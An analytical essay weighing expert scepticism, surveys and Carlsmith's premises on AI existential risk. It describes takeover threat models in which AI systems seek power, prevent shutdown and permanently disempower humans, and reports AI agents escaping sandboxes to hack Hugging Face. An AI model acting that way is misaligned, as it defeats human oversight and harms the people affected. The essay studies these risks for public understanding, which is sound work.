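# What expert doubt and the lack of recognised experts tell us about AI existential risk

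## What is being claimed when experts are cited against AI existential risk?

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. In May 2023, many prominent researchers signed a short public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider the danger extreme, count more than 300 AI scientists among the signatories. Their count appears in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

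People who doubt that AI poses an existential risk commonly give two replies that do not address the argument itself: that many experts do not believe it, and that nobody is really an expert on such a question. For a reader who cannot assess the technical case, these replies may be the only usable evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on exactly what the experts deny and how they came to deny it.

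### The catastrophe and the argument for it

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). A risk is existential if its bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom counted a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as endurable disasters because humanity could eventually recover from either.

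An existential catastrophe is premature human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction has to be premature to count because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down.

People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. If AI systems permanently took all power from humans, most writers on the subject would call that an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the claim that this loss of power would be a catastrophe as a separate step in the argument, since someone could accept that humans will lose power and still deny that the loss is a catastrophe. An expert who says only that AI will not kill everyone has not addressed this possibility.

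The risk argument is a chain of premises. Companies may build AI systems that outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. These systems may pursue their own goals for long periods without supervision. Those goals may not match what people want, because developers may not find out how to give a system the goals they intend. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to gain resources and to prevent people from switching it off, since both help it reach that goal. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. If people fail to correct such systems in time, humans permanently lose control of their future.

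The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) set out the chain as numbered premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability for each, and called it a "core argument" behind much of the concern. The argument has well-known weak points, and *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* collects several objections to a close relative of it. One is that AI systems may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans. Another is that greater competence may not overcome every other form of power. A third is that the reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which are also competent and pursue goals that differ from human welfare, so anyone who accepts it needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

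### Scepticism, disagreement and absence

Expert sceptics are people with relevant knowledge who say they doubt the claim that AI poses an existential risk, or doubt one of its premises. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind current AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He is the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

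LeCun gives reasons for his doubt, and they dispute different steps of the risk argument. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that at a press event in Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. The risk argument is about systems more capable than today's, so this remark is more about when the danger could arise than whether it could. He added that AI advances gradually, across many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule. That is a real objection to scenarios of sudden takeover, but it has less force against Carlsmith, who puts less emphasis than some others on very rapid escalation or on one actor coming to dominate the world. LeCun's claim that AI development under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft addresses the argument more directly, because it contradicts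 the premise that people will fail to keep the systems in check.

Refuting one step in an argument for existential risk still leaves other arguments for it. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), thinks that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. In his view, the basic danger is the power that a superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the system escapes control.

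A different observation is that people with relevant knowledge disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) says that prominent AI researchers "hold dramatically different views on the degree of risk". Its examples are Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. More than 100 experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. According to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts differ widely on how likely a loss of control over AI is. Citing only LeCun or only Hinton as what "the experts" think therefore leaves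 out this disagreement.

Expert absence is the lack of an established field whose members others recognise as competent to judge the risk claim. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to asserting this when they write, "Lack of expert consensus is a sign of an immature technical field." They are worried about the risk, but they concede that the disagreement does not establish their thesis. A sceptic could take the same immaturity as a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. Bengio and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem when they call evidence on AI's risks "slow to emerge and difficult to assess".

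These observations do not add up to one large objection, because scepticism counts as expert evidence only if the sceptic is an expert. Someone who holds that nobody is competent to judge the risk cannot also cite LeCun's verdict as expert evidence, though LeCun's reasons would still deserve to be considered on their merits.

A person may also be qualified to speak on only some of the claims they make. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected this five-year forecast and added that Coxon is in a position to speak to some of what he says, but "some is out of his expertise". Coxon's roughly three years at the two companies equip him to report what his colleagues believe, but that experience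 doesn't necessarily equip him to judge whether they are right. The same question about the limits of expertise applies to LeCun, who won his prize for work on how to make neural networks learn.

### Evidence about the question and evidence about the judge

Philosophers distinguish first-order evidence, which concerns the question itself, from higher-order evidence, which concerns how well somebody has judged the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the difference with a pilot, Aisha, who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She calculates from her gauges and maps that she does. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while the sufferer still feels clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

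The altitude is evidence about whether her arithmetic is reliable, but not about how much fuel is in the tank. Many philosophers conclude that she should become less confident that she will reach Hawaii, while others hold that she should still base her belief about the fuel on the gauges.

LeCun's interview with Forlini contains both first-order and higher-order evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun blames the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. That is a first-order point about why the systems got out and whether better engineering would have held them. He also says that many people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". That is a higher-order point about the reliability of the people giving the warnings, and it could be true even if AI were very dangerous. The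 word "godfather" in the headline is also higher-order evidence, in LeCun's favour.

Relying on such credentials is a fallacy, the appeal to authority, when someone could examine the argument and cites a famous name instead. Critics sometimes call any such reliance fallacious, but the charge fails when the person cannot examine the argument. The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic defence of relying on experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed that relativity physics is correct, although he could not read the books that support it, because he had good reason to believe that physicists had good reasons. Hardwig considers such a belief rational even when a layperson lacks the training to understand the experts' evidence. He argues that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

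This defence has two conditions. The first is that the person cited must be an expert, which for Hardwig means someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry into the matter at hand. Experts can still be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong than people who have not inquired. The second is that if people cite others who cite others, the chain must end with someone who holds the evidence. A distinguished computer scientist who has never worked through the risk argument does not meet the first condition for that argument.

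Hardwig also considers the case of a layperson who cannot find out who the experts are, which makes rational deference impossible. So if AI risk really has no experts, people cannot reach an answer by deferring to them. The absence of experts does not by itself make catastrophe more or less likely, and it is not grounds for assuming that AI is safe.

### How much one dismissal should count

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig makes trust in experts sound too blind, since a layperson can often learn something about an expert's interests, record and independence. He weighs an expert's opinion using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the AI case, the observation is that an expert dismisses the risk argument, and the claim is that the argument is sound, meaning that its premises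 are true and its conclusion follows.

Suppose a reader starts by giving the argument a 10% chance of being sound. In odds that is 1:9, one chance that it is sound against nine that it is flawed. Suppose also that the expert would dismiss the argument with 80% probability if it were flawed and with 40% probability if it were sound. The dismissal is twice as likely in the flawed case, so the likelihood ratio is 40/80, or 1/2. The reader multiplies:

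new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/18

Odds of 1:18 are one chance in nineteen, or about 5.3%, so a single dismissal has roughly halved the reader's estimate. Only the ratio of the two percentages matters, so 20% and 10% would have given the same result.

Under the same assumptions, the expert's acceptance of the argument would have raised the reader's estimate to 25%. If the expert must either dismiss the argument or accept it, the probability of acceptance is 60% if the argument is sound and 20% if it is flawed. Acceptance is therefore three times as likely if the argument is sound, so the odds become 3:9. Acceptance would change the estimate more than dismissal did because it would be more surprising, since the reader should have expected dismissal with a probability of 76%.

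None of these figures is the probability of catastrophe. The argument concludes only that the risk is substantial, so things may turn out well even if it is sound. If the argument is flawed, there may still be a danger it doesn't cover.

If an expert has never examined the argument and would dismiss it with 90% probability whether it was sound or flawed, the likelihood ratio is 90/90, or 1. The odds stay at 1:9 and the estimate at 10%, however eminent the expert or emphatic the dismissal. Some AI researchers may well fit this description. Field found that his least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence, though a person can know an idea without knowing its name. By the same arithmetic, someone who would warn of catastrophe whether the argument was sound or flawed gives the reader no reason to raise the estimate.

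More experts dismissing the risk does not necessarily strengthen the case against it. Goldman shows that if a second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second opinion adds no evidence. The same applies to any further expert like this.

So AI researchers' doubt could justify halving the reader's estimate of the risk, reducing it much further, or not changing it at all. That depends on what the researchers have examined, which premise they reject and whether they reached their views independently. The following sections cover which of these cases is the real one.

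## What do AI researchers say about the risk when they are asked?

Surveys give a better idea of what AI researchers think than press quotes do, because journalists tend to quote the researchers with the strongest opinions. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In every round, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or 10%.

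### Asking for a probability

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

In a general question, every respondent was asked to assume that unaided machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Each respondent also received one of three questions that explicitly mentioned the catastrophe.

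| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
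| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The direct questions come close to asking about existential catastrophe, because they include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Only the general question asks for a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if the machines exist.

A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or less. On the general question, 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most AI researchers therefore "do not believe" in the risk only in the sense that they think catastrophe will probably not happen. Most do not think the possibility is too remote to bother with, unless a one-in-twenty chance of extinction counts as remote.

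The median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. Loss of control is only one of those routes, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, and the gap is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, which leaves few answers between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for the broader question and 51% for loss of control, a difference that chance could produce in samples of this size.

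AI Impacts ran the newest round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. On the broad question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. With the three direct questions combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same mean and median, rounded.

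Researchers' median estimate of the danger doubled in a year, but this took a shift of only four or five percentage points in the share of respondents giving at least 10%. If one combines the three direct questions from 2023 in the same way, that share was already about 47%. Opinion has not moved steadily in one direction either. On the general question, the share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

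The December 2024 answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Cybernews asked them whether an AI that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by nine or ten points, and "a major risk to humanity" may mean much less than extinction.

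### Which premise researchers doubt

Two other parts of the 2023 survey partly show which step of the risk argument researchers reject, which a single probability for catastrophe does not show.

In its survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts summarised an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI. Russell argues that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which corresponds to the premise that developers may fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

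Researchers were more doubtful that AI would seek power. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, that such systems would "take actions to attain power". Carlsmith's argument depends on this trait, but it doesn't require the probability to be above one half or the behaviour to appear by 2043. The answers show that researchers doubt instrumental convergence more than they doubt the difficulty of specifying goals.

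### Asking for the main worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London think it is a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they object that AI Impacts, which they note has a focus on existential risk, treats researchers as though they had privileged access to the future. They argue that such questions reveal little about how uncertain researchers are or how widely they differ, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

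Part of this criticism is fair. Someone who has never worked out a probability can still answer "5", and the number looks more precise than the thinking behind it. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill at forecasting. The complaint about diversity is weaker, since Grace and colleagues publish the spread of individual answers, which runs from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism.

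In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking about extinction. They sorted 3,718 answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%.

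The team's publicity overstates this result. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked each person for only one worry, and no worry made up more than about a tenth of the answers. Privacy got 4.0% and bias 4.5%, which doesn't mean that AI researchers are unconcerned about privacy or bias.

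The 3.4% is also partly a result of how the team sorted the answers, because it counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. One answer under disempowerment predicted that humans would eventually lose power as AI systems became more capable, which could be an existential catastrophe. Adding all these categories to existential risk gives 12% at most, since one answer could fall into several of them and some of the answers were about something else. Even on this generous count, few researchers name these dangers first.

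That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because the survey found a similar order of priorities when it asked about concern. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% said the same about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, and 43% about such an AI causing a catastrophe. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist.

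A sceptic could also argue that someone who sincerely believed AI had a 10% chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone would surely think of that worry first and want the field to slow down. But in 2023 only 5% of respondents said that much slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. In 2024 the share preferring much slower progress was only 9%. Perhaps many of the probabilities are guesses that respondents would not act on. It's also possible that people sincerely hold such beliefs but give little thought to distant dangers, as many do with their own deaths. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat the 5% or 10% risk figures as considered estimates.

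People's worries also depend on what they expect AI to become. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which did not define AGI, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Some researchers may therefore seem unconcerned about catastrophe because they doubt that the dangerous kind of AI will ever exist.

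### Who is asked and who replies

Estimates depend much more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey about extinction and permanent human disempowerment before 2100, ahead of a summit on existential security they were attending. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. People who have made a career of reducing a danger can be expected to think it is large, so these figures describe opinion within that community rather than among AI researchers in general.

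Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people from safety teams are overrepresented.

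AI Impacts finds survey respondents through published papers, and the companies building the most advanced systems now publish less at the venues it uses. Its researchers therefore think the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from these companies. Nobody knows whether including more of them would raise the risk estimates. Company employees see the newest systems first, but they also have a financial interest in the technology, and safety staff may answer quite differently from their colleagues.

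Other samples of researchers have given less alarming answers. Grace and colleagues list several:

- In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.
- In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.
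- In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic.

The linguists' result is the best survey evidence for scepticism, since nearly two-thirds of them denied that such a catastrophe was even plausible. But it is hard to compare with a median of 5%. The linguists were considering a wider class of disasters than extinction, because a nuclear war might leave survivors who rebuild. People also interpret "plausible" differently, and someone who gives a catastrophe a 3% chance could honestly answer either way.

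The threshold a survey sets for catastrophe can also make experts sound more alarmed than they are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The examples given were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A large cyberattack could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these figures are not estimates of existential risk.

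Most people invited to the large surveys never replied. The response rate for AI Impacts was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and only about 5.3% of those invited finished it. Rates this low are normal for surveys with long invitation lists, but they leave room for a large selection effect, where the results are distorted because people who answer differ systematically from those who don't.

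In the 2024 round, about 10% of the people invited replied, and 51% of those who answered the extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the researchers who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, to about 95%, if they all would have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is believable, but the answers alone don't rule out either. Treating 51% as representative therefore requires other reasons to think that the researchers who didn't reply are similar to those who did.

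Grace and colleagues tried to limit self-selection in their 2023 survey. They paid participants, which draws in researchers with no particular interest in the subject, and revealed little about the survey's content beforehand. Most groups responded at similar rates, and their checks found no bias large enough to change the results much. These precautions make it less likely that worried researchers were especially likely to take part, but they don't rule it out, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't respond. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they say that some self-selection is likely in their results.

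### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has objected that AI Impacts' survey questions presuppose the danger they are meant to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise suggests that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, arguing that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underestimate how robust it is.

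The objection combines two worries. One is that researchers who find the questions loaded may give up, leaving only those who take the danger seriously. The completion figures largely remove this worry for 2023, when 95% of those who began the survey finished it and more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. Even if everyone who skipped the question about losing control had given a probability of zero, the share giving at least 10% would have fallen only from 51% to about 46%. The 2022 round is less secure, since only 73% finished. The figures also don't cover researchers who declined the invitation because they already knew and disliked the survey.

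The other worry is that asking about extinction from AI may itself raise people's estimates. Someone who has never considered it may hesitate to write zero and choose a small round number instead. AI Impacts used several versions of the question, which makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. The general question offers good outcomes alongside bad ones, so it is less leading. It also assumes that the powerful machines exist and counts any extremely bad result, both of which should push its answers above those to the direct questions. But its answers were lower, with 38% of respondents giving a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% for the versions that named the catastrophe on its own.

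The wording probably inflates the direct answers somewhat, but it doesn't explain the concern, because the median on the general question was also 5%. The respondents also don't seem to have felt pressure to sound worried. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

These checks don't resolve a deeper version of the objection. All the questions ask for a percentage, and a respondent who thinks of 1% as the smallest serious answer has no way to express a one-in-a-million risk. In a forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave far lower answers. AI researchers have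 more practice with numbers, so their answers may vary less, but nobody has shown that their 5% estimate would hold up if the question were changed in the same way.

### One survey with two readings

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked leading AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Most chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni took to mean that they saw no threat for the foreseeable future.

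Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that experts were indeed worried. They did not dispute the answers, but pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and drawn a conclusion about how dangerous it was. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 40 years may be very worried about it, particularly if making it safe could take decades. The answers also do not show that the researchers were worried, because Etzioni did not ask them whether they were.

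The AI Impacts surveys include a question about the risk, and the answers support neither side's claim to speak for the field. Most respondents do not treat the risk as negligible, but there is no consensus that it is serious, and large minorities give it very low odds.

In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, and 10.3% about its effects on society. Grace and colleagues mention these figures as a sign that committed activists did not dominate the sample. But many of the roughly 90% who had not thought extensively about AI's effects on society may never have examined the risk argument. If so, the probabilities of catastrophe they gave, low or high, are little evidence about whether that argument is sound.

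## When does doubt about the date count as doubt about the risk?

When superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be are different questions, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out to Etzioni, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. For any year, the risk of an AI catastrophe is the product of two probabilities:

risk by that year = chance that the relevant AI exists by then × conditional risk

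Someone who expects the AI to arrive late will think it less likely to exist by any nearby year. This doesn't change their probability of catastrophe if the AI does exist, unless they also have a reason to think that AI which arrives late will be safer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gives a probability for each premise of his argument, so we can change one and see how the overall estimate changes. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some of the work that brings power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Everything in the table has to happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

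| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
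| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but left the six original figures unchanged. He had already warned that they were unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. We can still use the figures to show how doubt about one premise affects the total, even if none of them is right.

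Only the first premise is a timeline. The probabilities of the other five multiply to 7.9%, which is the conditional risk (strictly, the risk given that people can build APS systems, whether or not anyone does). Carlsmith encourages readers with different forecasts to substitute their own numbers. A sceptic might accept his probabilities for the other premises but think there is only a 30% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070.

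| Assumptions | Chance that APS systems are feasible by 2070 | Conditional risk | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 2021 figures | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Later arrival | 30% | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| Later arrival, and premise 3 falls from 40% to 20% | 30% | 4.0% | 1.2% |

In the second row, the sceptic more than halves the estimated risk by 2070 without giving any reason to think that the systems will be safe. Much of the risk now falls after 2070 instead. If the sceptic thinks there is a 90% chance that people will eventually be able to build APS systems, and the conditional risk stays at 7.9%, the risk over the whole future is 7.1%. Carlsmith likewise says that a later deadline would raise his estimate. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see it.

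The third row adds the assumption that later arrival makes alignment easier. Carlsmith remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If researchers use a delay well, the conditional risk falls too. But a sceptic who relies on this has to defend a separate claim about what researchers will achieve.

If APS systems arrive in 2068, only two years remain for a catastrophe to happen by 2070, so late arrival lowers the conditional risk by 2070 even if the systems are just as dangerous. That reduction disappears when the deadline moves to 2100.

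Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers, avoid the problem in *AI Survival Stories* by considering a period of a few thousand years. They reduce the risk argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough.
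- Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any systems that do have such goals.

A fifty-year delay barely changes the chance that powerful AI will exist at some point in the next few thousand years, so it isn't on the list of ways humanity could survive. The delay could matter by making a ban, safe goals or reliable detection more likely, but humanity would then survive because of one of those.

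### What the sceptics are doubting

Public statements of doubt about AI risk concern different parts of this calculation, but people often quote them as if they meant the same thing. The purest example of doubt about the date comes from Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In March 2015 he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that either might become a serious problem one day, but saw no point in working on it yet.

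Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that Ng's comparison was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggested that a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there. Ng's doubt later broadened, and in 2023 he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose a meaningful risk of extinction. That is doubt about the risk itself, whatever the date.

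#### Doubt about the present method

Many AI researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. The best-known evidence is a survey that accompanied a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025). Its main result, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, is that 76% of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, 67% of the participants came from academia and 53% from North America, so the survey is weaker evidence of what researchers in Asia or at the companies doing the scaling think.

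This result doesn't show that 76% think AGI is far away, because someone could expect current approaches to fail and still expect a new idea to succeed within ten years. It also isn't evidence about whether AGI would be safe. Russell's example shows why these opinions need separating. He told *New Scientist* that the vast investment in scaling seemed misplaced to him, yet he co-chaired the ethics and safety chapter of the same AAAI report. That chapter treats the loss of control over AI as a serious concern and describes today's alignment techniques as extremely brittle.

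The respondents also showed some concern about risk. Asked to choose between two priorities, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. "Risks" here could mean anything from biased software to extinction, so this isn't evidence that they fear a catastrophe. But it does mean the 76% figure is a poor summary of their views on safety.

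LeCun also rejects the present method. In February 2023 he wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were an "off-ramp" on the highway towards human-level AI. But he didn't go on to predict a distant date, and in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. If he is right, most people alive today will see it, so the timeline can't be why he is unconcerned about extinction.

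Marcus made a similar criticism of the dominant approach in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. A year later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and argued that unreliable AI could do serious damage long before anyone built AGI. In July 2025 he wrote that his estimate of the chance of doom was still low but had risen because of how recklessly he thought Elon Musk was developing AI, not because of a change of method or a new timeline.

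If AGI needs a new method, that could make the danger larger or smaller. LeCun favours a different design, in which a system plans its actions to satisfy built-in objectives and safety constraints, and he argues that this would be easier to control. But a new method could make much of today's safety research irrelevant. Carlsmith notes that the timeline affects how much we can learn about future risks from present-day systems. So a sceptic who expects AGI to be nothing like current AI can't take much comfort from current AI's good behaviour.

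#### Doubt that such AI is possible

A stronger objection is that people will never build the relevant AI, as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They claim that human intelligence comes from a kind of complex system that nobody can model mathematically well enough to reproduce in a computer. Only this claim about arrival would eliminate the risk from such AI entirely, because it puts the chance of arrival at zero for every year.

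It needs to be a very strong claim, however. Cappelen and colleagues consider the milder idea that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so it may make no sense to call a machine more intelligent than people overall. They reply that AI of roughly human ability could still threaten humanity. Carlsmith's argument would also survive if superintelligence were incoherent, since an APS system only has to outperform people at some kinds of work that bring power.

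#### Doubt about the danger

Some sceptics accept that highly capable AI may come but deny that it would try to take power. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (September 2019) that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". They argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and that machines have no such history. If this is right, the risk conditional on AGI being built is lower, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130.

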